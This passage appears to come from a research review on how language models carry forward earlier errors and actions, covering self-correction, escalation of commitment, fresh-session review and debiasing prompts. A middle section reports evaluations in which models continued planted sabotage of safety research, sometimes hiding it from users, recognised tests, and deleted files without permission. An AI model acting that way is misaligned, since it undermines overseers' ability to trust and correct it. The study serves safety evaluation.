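Given 100 planted errors, the model with accuracies of 28% and 80% leaves 72 uncorrected in its own turn. It would also miss 20 of those in the user's message, so the other 52 are activation failures, assuming that it can correct in the user's message whatever it corrects in its own turn. Activation failure therefore explains most of the uncorrected errors. By contrast, if a small model leaves 100 natural errors uncorrected in its own turn but corrects 7 of them in the user's message, activation failure explains only those 7, and the other 93 may be beyond the model's ability.

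Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound, because a model might also fail to use its knowledge when the error is in a user's message. That is fair as a claim about knowledge, but it is less clear that the role label caused even these few corrections. The collections contain only mistakes that the models had failed to correct, so almost any second attempt would fix some of them by luck. The paper doesn't report a control in which the models get another attempt with the error still in their own turn.

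Planted errors show that a model can be able to correct an error and still fail to do so, which natural errors could hardly have shown. For small models, the results with natural errors suggest that this failure accounts for only a modest share of ordinary mistakes. A larger model may well catch more of its own mistakes when a user presents them, but Tsui did not run this test on one.

### Correction phrases in the training data

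Tsui attributes the blind spot to instruction tuning, in which models rarely see anyone correct a mistake halfway through an answer. People who write example answers tend to write polished ones, and people who rate answers prefer them. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several public training sets. In five ordinary sets, the median example contained none, and the example at the 95th percentile contained only one. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170 per example. Reasoning traces are far longer than ordinary answers, so length explains some of the difference.

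Tsui tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, in two passes, on 5,306 short reasoning traces that contained corrections. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0%, averaged over the three sets of errors. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting rather than the facts it needed for the benchmark.

The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because part of that figure comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the errors were in the model's own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when they were in the user's message. The blind spot there fell from 97% to 35%. It would have fallen only to 44% if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%.

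Reasoning models, which train on far more text of this kind, had small or even negative blind spots. The clearest comparison is between the two modes of one Qwen3 model, which use the same network. With errors in its own turn, Qwen3-32B had an average accuracy of 4.5% with thinking off and 89.4% with thinking on. Its low accuracy with thinking off therefore can't be due to a lack of knowledge of what comes after A.

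### "Wait" and the direction for conversational role

Appending the word "Wait" to the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It brought DeepSeek-V3 from 56.7% to 90.2%, about level with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. "But" and "However" helped less. This is strong evidence that the models could have corrected many of the planted errors. "Wait" both suggests that something may be wrong and stops the model from ending its turn. Its value as a remedy is harder to judge, because every problem in the benchmark contains an error, and the word might do harm after a right answer.

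Tsui then looked for the role effect inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each GSM8K problem, he recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two sets gives what he calls the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it while the model reads an error in its own turn should make the activations more like those for a user's error.

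This raised accuracy on GSM8K errors in the model's own turn. At the greatest strength, Llama went from 1.9% to 31.4% and Qwen from 19.0% to 60.8%. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction barely changed either model's accuracy. The GSM8K direction also worked on PRM800K, and for Llama on the very easy questions, so it isn't tied to the content of particular problems. But it closed only part of the gap, since Llama had scored 65.2% and Qwen 89.5% with the same errors in the user's message.

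"Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction in either model, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining that people who write "Wait" usually go on to reconsider.

What the direction represents is less certain. At the greatest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it corrected the error, as if a user's message had just ended. The direction may therefore encode "it is time to reply" as much as "somebody else wrote this", and Tsui limits his claim to conversational role for this reason. (Authorship can matter by itself, since Gemma 3 stopped favouring its visible first answer when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answer to another model, but that was a test of choices and not of error correction.)

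### A theory of growing errors

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, from July 2026, offers a formal explanation. It treats an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state h and asks whether the disturbance grows as the model writes. For each step t, the matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in one state changes the next. Multiplying these matrices over a text of T steps gives the error-propagation operator:

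F = J_T · … · J₂ · J₁

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If someone applies F again and again, disturbances die away when ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow when it is 1 or more. The paper's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. A second theorem gives a threshold for words such as "Wait". If κ measures how strongly the word disturbs the state, on a scale from 0 to 1, the word triggers a correction only if

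κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The theory assumes that no single step can magnify a disturbance without limit, that each state equals the previous one plus an update, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. The second assumption is doubtful for transformers, the networks used in nearly all language models, because they add updates from layer to layer within one token, not from one token to the next. A fourth assumption, about the size of training updates, matters only for a theorem on reinforcement learning.

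A more serious problem is that F doesn't include role labels. The blind spot is a difference in how the model handles the same text in two positions, so a theory of it has to account for the effect of position. The proof distinguishes the two cases only by treating a user's error as a fixed token and an internal error as a disturbance. In Tsui's experiment, both errors enter the model as fixed tokens because he planted both.

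The mathematics also has gaps. The spectral radius describes what happens when F acts many times, but a reply passes through F only once. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but applying it once turns a disturbance of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5). A growing disturbance also need not be harder to notice. In the proof of the threshold, the calculation gives κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but the text then gives the opposite inequality.

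The paper claims to recover Tsui's result for "Wait". It gives "Wait" a κ of about 0.243 and compares this with the threshold of 0.026 at ρ = 0.95. But by the main theorem there is no blind spot to remove at ρ = 0.95, and the paper itself calls the threshold vacuous for ρ ≥ 1. The paper reports that ρ was above 1 in ordinary models and below 1 in reasoning models. That pattern would be interesting if others can reproduce it, but the theory doesn't work as an explanation of the role effect.

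### Naming an error and reaching the right answer

*Self-Correction Bench* scores final answers. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model flags a particular claim as wrong, and the two measures differ sharply.

The researchers let a model reason about a problem and then inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into its thoughts. They kept only the cases in which the model continued without objecting. In one condition, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the others, they left the original claim in place but first added an identical copy as a user's message, as the result from a calculator tool, or in a system message marked as memory. A single language model judged whether each reply identified the claim as wrong. The experiment covered nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with 30 problems for each of 12 combinations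 of model and subject.

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one kind of relabelling significantly raised the rate at which the model rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations already had high rejection rates. For two of the models on arithmetic problems, the table also shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

| Second copy of the claim | Qwen2.5-72B, error named | Qwen2.5-72B, answer right | Llama-3.3-70B, error named | Llama-3.3-70B, answer right |
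|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| In a user's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| As a calculator result | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| In a memory block | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

When the error appeared only in its own thoughts, Llama never named it, but still worked out the correct value and reached the right answer in 70% of cases. With the memory block, it named the error most often but was least accurate. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but 30 problems are only enough to rule out very large effects. Tsui's formula, applied to the rates of right answers with no second copy and with a copy in a user's message, gives a blind spot of about 12% for both models. The request for an audit may be one reason why this is so much lower than 64.5%.

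Whether the model announces a correction or makes it silently matters when someone else uses its reasoning. A person or program that reads the reasoning may use the 96, even if the final answer is right. For a user who only wants the answer, a silent correction is just as good.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to what they call addressability. In their view, instruction tuning teaches models to respond to claims from outside, so a model can name and reject a claim in a memory block but not a line in its own thoughts. Repeating the claim inside Qwen's thoughts raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, so the extra copy can't explain much of the gain. Telling the model to distrust its earlier thoughts didn't help.

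The role label doesn't seem to be the whole cause, however. When the team kept the system message but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense tag, Qwen named the error in 30.0% of cases, compared with 33.3% for plain square brackets with no role. A tag reading "retrieved" reached 63.3%, close to the 70.0% for "memory". For Qwen, at least, much of the effect comes from words that describe the kind of text the model is reading.

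The team also planted wrong claims in problems that Qwen had solved. Qwen's final answer adopted the claim 83% of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or memory. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which Qwen usually reached the right answer despite a wrong claim in its thoughts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The low rate for memory depends on the prompt, since adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

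Reasoning training reduced the effect in these tests but did not always remove it. DeepSeek-R1 named the error in all 57 of its trials, wherever the claim appeared. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, named it in 53.3% of cases when there was no second copy and in 83.3% when a memory block contained one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that even when nobody asks for a correction, models tend to rate the same work more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it.

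## Continuing a course of action already begun

A language model working as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps, may stick to a bad plan just as it sticks to a bad answer. The equivalent in people is escalation of commitment, putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive bias in language models, credits Barry Staw with documenting it in organisations in 1976 and treats it together with the sunk cost fallacy, letting money already spent influence a decision.

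Escalation differs from anchoring, which distorts an estimate. Anchoring might lead a manager who has spent £8 million on a machine to overestimate its value because that figure is in mind. A manager who escalates may know exactly what the machine is worth and carry on regardless.

Carrying on can also be rational. Suppose the machine needs another £3 million and will then earn £4 million. The project as a whole loses £7 million, but stopping now loses £8 million, so the firm should finish it. In general, it should continue if

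value when finished − remaining cost > value of the best alternative

The £8 million doesn't appear in this formula. Past spending matters only because it has reduced the remaining cost. An agent that persists with a plan is therefore escalating only if it would have chosen differently given the same prospects and no earlier investment.

### Investment decisions

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's original experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In Staw's experiment, people were most likely to escalate when they had made the first investment themselves and it had gone badly. The model played a financial executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, saw five years of results, and then divided another $20 million between them. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. Each row of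 the table averages 500 trials.

| Who made the first investment | Results | Later money for the same division |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Bad | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and did so slightly more when it had made the failed choice itself, which is the reverse of the human pattern. When it acted as an adviser to a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, it supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

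Escalation did appear when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. The escalation rate was 46.2% when one copy had the final say and 99.2% when the two were equals. These figures need checking, because the paper also gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the average shares of the budget that went to one division. It reports an overall average of 0.487, but the two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The paired models also never saw good results, so there is no baseline for how often they would have favoured the same division anyway.

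In the last test, the prompt described a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. The division was in decline, and the executive had stock options that depended on it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the declining division 68.95% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in nearly every trial. Barkett and colleagues call this escalation, but the model had made no earlier decision itself. It may have written what such a person would do, and someone whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it. The test had no version of the prompt without the personal details, so the paper compares the result with an even split, which an unbiased executive might not choose.

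The first test was the only one in which the model decided alone after its own earlier decision had failed, and it didn't escalate. Kraishan found a similar result in 2026 using management scenarios, where escalation in seven models tended to go in the opposite direction from that in humans. But according to *CogBias*, Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even if the expected value favoured stopping. The models and tasks differ too much to tell whether newer models have improved.

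### Continuing sabotage from an earlier history

In an investment task, the worst outcome is wasted money. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) tested a course of action that was itself harmful. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company. In one part of the test, the models received ordinary safety research tasks and had the opportunity to undermine them. None did so in any run.

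In the other part, the continuation evaluation, the sabotage had already begun. A separate model wrote realistic histories in which an agent reasons about undermining the research and starts to do it. The researchers cut these histories at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own past. They recorded whether it disclosed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it. The whole suite has 297 scenarios. According to UK AISI's post on the evaluation, some of them involve research that threatens the tested model's continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts, with human review.

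AISI repeated the tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The table shows the results of both rounds. "Mismatch" is the share of active continuations in which the model's output did not match its reasoning, counting only histories that included reasoning.

| Model | Continued, April | Mismatch, April | Continued, June | Mismatch, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
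| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% | not reported | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% | not reported | not reported |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% | 2% | 68% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | no cases | 1% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | 1% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | not tested | not tested | 14% | 69% |

The two rounds aren't directly comparable. In April, AISI tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, while in June it tested the release versions and used new methods to make the scenarios realistic. Either change could explain why Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2%. The version matters a lot, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives a rate of 12% for an even earlier version. Within the June round, though, Mythos 5 continued sabotage seven times as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists no section on this test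 in its contents.

### Reasoning that differs from the output

A mismatch means the model reasons about sabotage in its trace but presents the work to the user as harmless. If histories with and without reasoning led to similar behaviour, Mythos 5 would have continued covertly in about 10% of all runs (0.14 × 0.69), compared with about 1% for Mythos Preview in the same round. The percentages for models that rarely continued are presumably based on few cases.

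UK AISI doesn't know what causes the mismatch. The model may be continuing the concealment along with the sabotage, because an agent that secretly undermines research would normally hide it. That can't fully explain the mismatch, since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 continued some of the sabotage but didn't usually hide it. Anyone who read only the output would have missed most of the continuations by the two Mythos models.

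Mythos 5 also refused part of a safety research task least often of the four models in the June round, in 7.2% of cases compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the others. A general tendency to continue whatever task is in the context could explain both results, but four models are too few to establish a link.

### What the rates say about ordinary use

In ordinary use, a model would face a history like these only if some model had already started the sabotage, and AISI saw no model start it. This is limited reassurance, since finding no sabotage in 297 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The models may also have behaved well because they recognised a test. When AISI showed Mythos 5 pairs of real transcripts and synthetic reproductions, the model identified the real one 84% of the time.

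Anthropic called the susceptibility of Mythos Preview "a fairly narrow weakness". AISI gives several reasons to care about it anyway:

- An agent may take a small harmful step because it misunderstood the user, and then build on it.
- One model may inherit a task that another model has begun to sabotage.
- A model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start it elsewhere, although nobody has established this.

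Histories from real use are less artificial. To test both Mythos models, Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut them just before that action. Other models then continued from the same point. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were both more prone to destructive actions than Opus 4.8. These histories contain the steps before a harmful action but not necessarily the action itself, so they test whether a model makes the same bad choice more than whether it continues with one already made.

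Tests in which a model continues an earlier session also have a selection problem. Two models may each act destructively in 1% of sessions, but in different kinds of session. If the histories come from the first model's failures, it will look worse than the second. Anthropic found this pattern in earlier experiments of the same kind, where models acted destructively more often when they continued their own sessions. Taking histories from both models helps. When Anthropic did so, Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both sets of histories, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the history.

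### Recognising a past that someone else wrote

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it did not write the earlier turns attributed to it. Kirk and colleagues call this ability prefill awareness and found little of it in any of their four models. Two months later, Wang and colleagues reported considerably more in some models. They gave models histories of serious misconduct, let them continue, and then asked whether the earlier turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the histories.

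That figure is hard to interpret because a model that disowned everything that looked bad would also score well. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how often Opus 4.5 disowns misconduct that really is its own, because they had no examples of it producing such behaviour unaided. On ordinary programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than unsuccessful work, and Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successes. The testing software had also inserted hidden tags into some of GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the answers.

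The experiments on harmless preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters, had proper controls. They found almost no correlation (0.08) between recognising inserted text as foreign and moving away from it, across models and types of insertion. In about half of the cases where Opus 4.5 abandoned a view inserted in an imitation reasoning block, it did not identify the text as foreign when asked. When the insertion was the opening of its visible answer, Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign but had still followed it in 28% of cases, and abandoned the inserted view without identifying the text in 12%.

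Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. Claude models detected inserted reasoning more often when another model had rephrased it, but they were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. A model can therefore abandon an inserted course of action because it prefers another, without recognising that the text was inserted.

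In a further experiment with 2,772 items based on ordinary conversations, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the assistant's turns. Several models could identify the replacements when asked, but when told only to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned them, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

### Stopping without reporting

The gap between avoiding an error and reporting it also matters for misconduct. Suppose an agent inherits an analysis in which an earlier step covertly corrupted the data. If the agent does its own step honestly but hands in the result without mentioning the corruption, the sabotage still succeeds, even though the agent didn't actively continue it. A low rate of active continuation therefore doesn't mean a high rate of reporting. Similarly, a model can reach the right answer after a planted arithmetic error without mentioning the error.

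Prefill awareness also makes the continuation rates themselves harder to interpret. Let f be the share of runs in which a model treats the history as someone else's. Then

observed rate = f × (rate when treated as foreign) + (1 − f) × (rate when treated as its own)

Suppose the observed rate is 3% and the model never continues a history that it treats as foreign. If it treats 5% of histories as foreign, the rate for those it treats as its own is about 3.2%. If it treats 88% as foreign, that rate is 25%. Kirk and colleagues measured low awareness, which suggests the smaller correction. However, the 88% comes from Opus 4.5, which they did not test, and Wang and colleagues found that detection depends strongly on how the model is asked. With the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

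The test could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that recognises an artificial history may play along, taking the whole situation for fiction. It would help to compare rates between cases where the model treats the history as its own and cases where it doesn't. But asking the model beforehand who wrote the history may change its behaviour, and an answer given afterwards doesn't show what influenced the model while it was acting.

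### Commitment to a plan or inference about the agent

A model may continue sabotage without being committed to it, because it infers from the history what kind of agent it is supposed to be and acts accordingly. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) reports that a record of past harmful actions can, in some circumstances, lead current models to choose harmful actions they would otherwise avoid, and suggests that the models treat the record as a demonstration of how the agent behaves.

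Such an inference can quickly become strong. Suppose one agent in a hundred is a saboteur, and each suspicious step in the history is 50 times as likely to come from a saboteur as from an honest agent. The probability that the history depicts a saboteur is 34% after one such step and 96% after two. A model that only predicted the next piece of text would then usually continue the sabotage. These models continued it in 0% to 14% of cases, so their training must usually override the inference.

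The o4-mini results fit inference from the prompt better than commitment to an earlier choice. The model abandoned its own failed investment but favoured the declining division when the prompt described a person with strong reasons to keep supporting it. A model can also treat the history as evidence about the task. If nobody objected to the earlier steps, it may conclude that the user wants more of the same, which requires neither a commitment nor a belief about its own character.

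Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the history at a time. If commitment to the plan causes continuation, then increasing the effort already spent, without making the agent look any worse, should increase continuation. If the misconduct came in an earlier, finished task, there would be no plan to continue, so any rise in misconduct on a new task would suggest that the model had inferred something about the agent. A clear statement that the user never wanted the earlier steps should stop a model that had misread the task, but might not stop one that was committed to the plan. Relabelling the history as another agent's work would be less informative, because it would weaken both the commitment and the model's reason to treat the history as evidence about itself.

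## Fresh starts and arguing for the opposite

If an earlier answer pulls a model's later work towards it, the obvious remedies are to remove the answer from the context or to keep it and ask for reasons against it. Suppose the model writes 67 in the café sum because sampling happened to pick a token with a probability of 3%. In a fresh context it will almost certainly write 57. But if it misreads the problem and counts the broken cups as sold, it will answer £144 however often it starts again. Asking for reasons against £144 might expose the misreading, but the old working stays in the context and can still influence the new working.

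### Sampling several answers and voting

The simplest fresh start is to run the model several times on the same question and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. A majority of three samples is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

This assumes that the model has the same 70% chance on every question. If it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, its average is still 70%, but the vote is right 97.2% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, or 73.6% overall. If it always gets 70% of the questions right and has a fixed misconception about the rest, all three samples agree and voting doesn't help. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the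 time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. The samples fail on the same questions because the same network produces all of them.

Huang and colleagues measured how much voting and debate each improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, using the same number of responses for both. In the debate, three copies of the model answered separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

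| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

If GPT-3.5 had the same 76.7% chance of answering each problem correctly, a vote among nine answers would score at least 96%. The vote actually scored 88.2%, so it achieved less than 60% of the expected improvement over a single answer.

Debate did even worse. It starts with three independent answers, which score 82.5% by voting alone, so the six responses written during the debate added only half a point. This is probably because each of those responses depended on earlier answers, so a wrong one could spread, whereas a new sample is a separate attempt. Huang and colleagues see debate as another way to reach consistency, in which the final answer comes from the models' discussion instead of a vote count.

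Agreement between samples can also mislead with models newer than GPT-3.5. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task in a set from banking, law and consulting ten times. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. Across five sets of office and programming tasks, voting raised the average score only from 49.6 to 50.4.

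### Reviewing finished work in a fresh session

Repeating a whole task takes a lot of work if it produces a long document. It is less work to keep the document, drop the conversation that produced it, and ask for a review in a new session. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total, such as a business-day calculator that counts Saturdays.

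Opus reviewed every artefact under four conditions, three times each. It worked in the original session, in the original session for a second time, in a new session with the original request and the artefact, or in a new session with the artefact alone. The last is Cross-Context Review. A program matched the findings to the planted errors and computed F1, which combines precision (the share of findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found):

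F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, with an F1 of 28.6% against 24.5% for a single review in the original session. Song later checked the records and found that, in one of the three original-session runs, 92% of the error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not have come from the model. Without that run, the original session scored 27.1% and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs. Song's October 2026 reanalysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gives the same two scores and the same conclusion.

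The fresh session did beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7% (p = 0.004), but language may have affected this comparison. The fresh sessions mostly wrote their reviews in English, and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean. The program looked for matching keywords in Korean descriptions of the errors. Song also planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that had led to them. A fresh session might help more with errors that came from the model's own reasoning earlier in the conversation.

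The October paper also measured the overlap between the errors that different reviews found, dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. Overlap was 52% on average between two fresh Opus sessions and 60% between a fresh session and an original one. Removing the conversation therefore made no visible difference to which errors Opus could find. Overlap with other companies' models was lower, at 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

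Adding a review by a second model seems to catch more errors than adding a second session with the same model. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two by Opus found 64 (42.7%). But this may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than those by Opus.

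More rounds of review made the results noisier. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song had a fresh session review each artefact and put questions to another session acting as the author. A new reviewer then received the answers. The share of planted errors found rose from 53% to 61%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per artefact and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. These scores are higher than in the first paper because Song changed the matching program. The second round produced about nine new false alarms for every new error it found. Song suggests that a reviewer who has to report something new will invent errors once the easy ones have been found.

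Part of the fall in F1 comes from the scoring, which penalised the second reviewer for finding the same error again. Leaving out duplicates shrinks the drop from 0.07 to about 0.04, by a rough calculation from the averages. Some "false alarms" may also be real defects that nobody planted. Still, a user who acts on every finding would make many needless changes, and some of those would spoil correct work.

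### Cutting the trace before the mistake

Going back to the question also throws away any good work that came before the error. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more selective restart. Its method, trap-aware adaptive restart, finds the first serious wrong commitment in a reasoning trace, deletes it and everything after it, and lets the model continue from there. In one geometry problem, the wrong commitment was an unjustified assumption that a set of points lay on a single circle.

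To train a program to find such mistakes, the researchers collected traces from four reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. They gave another language model, GLM-4.7, the correct answers and had it mark the first wrong commitment in each trace. It found one in 89% of 484 failed traces. This high rate is less surprising because nearly every wrong solution has a first serious mistake and the instructions told GLM-4.7 to look for one. The researchers also resampled each trace from later points to estimate how often the model would recover without help.

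They then trained a small Qwen3 model to predict where the mistake is and the probability of recovery, p, without seeing the answer. If p is at least 0.6, the method leaves the trace alone. If p is between 0.1 and 0.6, it cuts the trace just before the mistake and samples a new continuation. If p is 0.1 or below, it also raises the temperature or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

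Restarts worked best from just before the predicted mistake. From there, GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the researchers kept the mistake and restarted from a later passage in which the model was already questioning it, and 4.3% from random points. Two smaller models showed the same order. This agrees with Tyen and colleagues' earlier finding that PaLM 2 could often repair a trace once they had removed the wrong step. But more than 80% of GPT-OSS-20B's restarts from before the mistake still failed, probably because the model repeated the mistake or made another.

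The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and science tests, and the extra text that the restarts required.

| Model | Average of four samples (%) | With restarts (%) | Extra tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9 | 50.6 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 64.5 | 69.1 | 29.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6 | 79.2 | 20.1 |

Only the 8-billion-parameter model gained much from restarts. Four of the five tests contain just 30 problems each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that restarts help the largest model less because its reasoning is often nearly right, and an unnecessary restart discards useful work.

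The comparison also favours the method because the baseline is the average accuracy of four separate samples. A majority vote over the same four would probably score higher with almost no extra text, but the main results don't include one. The two methods could be combined by taking a vote over the restarted traces, though it is unclear how much restarts would add to voting. The method also needs access to the full reasoning trace and the ability to cut it, which many commercial models don't allow.

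### Considering the opposite

The second kind of remedy comes from psychology. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies with conflicting results about whether it deters murder. People told to be fair and unbiased still judged the evidence in their own favour. The bias largely disappeared when people had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. In language models, too, He and colleagues found that a general instruction had little effect, as beliefs became almost as entrenched when a prompt asked for critical thinking as when it did not.

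Jhaveri and colleagues tried two more specific prompts on their number game, in which a model proposes triples to discover a hidden rule. The first, Think-in-Opposites, instructed the model to pick one feature of the example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. If the new triple still fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. Given 12, −36, −36, a model testing whether the last two numbers must be equal would try a triple in which they differ.

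With the second prompt, Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, one for triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other triples, called MED. The feedback after each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". It contains the same information, but a triple that breaks the hidden rule is now an example of a group the model is trying to describe. The table gives averages over the models tested.

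| Models | Standard prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on, games solved | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Thinking off, games solved | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Thinking on, ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Dual-Goal clearly improved results only for models that reason before they answer. When Qwen3-32B answered without thinking, Dual-Goal lowered its success rate from 33% to 10%. Describing two rules may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately.

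Running more tests that contradict the guess does not fully explain the improvement either. Dual-Goal raised the share of such tests much more than Think-in-Opposites did, yet the models solved about as many games with either prompt. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37, while its success rate rose from 50% to 59%. The prompt also explains how to interpret a result, which may help a model whichever triples it chooses.

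To see whether a model could learn the habit, Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own responses to the Think-in-Opposites prompt. They then tested it on competition mathematics problems, telling it when an answer was wrong and letting it try again, up to five times. The trained model solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, compared with 33% for the original. A 32-billion-parameter version improved from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. The transfer from a number game to mathematics is surprising, but the test didn't measure whether the model would abandon correct answers, because a problem counted as solved once any attempt was right.

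### Remedies for anchoring

It is less clear that arguing for the opposite would help with numerical anchors. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun tried several prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, including step-by-step reasoning, an instruction to ignore the hint, and a request to reflect on the answer. None effectively reduced anchoring when the hint was an "expert" opinion. Huang, Bie and colleagues found that none of their remedies removed anchoring, although reasoning reduced it most.

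Lou and Sun don't list a strategy that specifically prompts the model to explain why the hint might be too high or too low, which would be the closest equivalent of considering the opposite. A second anchor did seem to help. On one question, GPT-4's average answer without hints was 10.00. With step-by-step reasoning, one hint raised the average to 13.52 and another lowered it to 8.73. When the prompt included both hints, the average was 10.07. Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from several angles.

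The two pulls roughly cancelled in this case because one hint was above the model's own estimate and the other was below it. If both had been too high, the second would not have offset the first. A user who doesn't know the answer can't be sure of picking hints on either side of it. Asking the model for an estimate in a fresh context avoids the problem if the anchor came from the conversation and not from the question itself.

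### Asking for a counterargument and announcing an error

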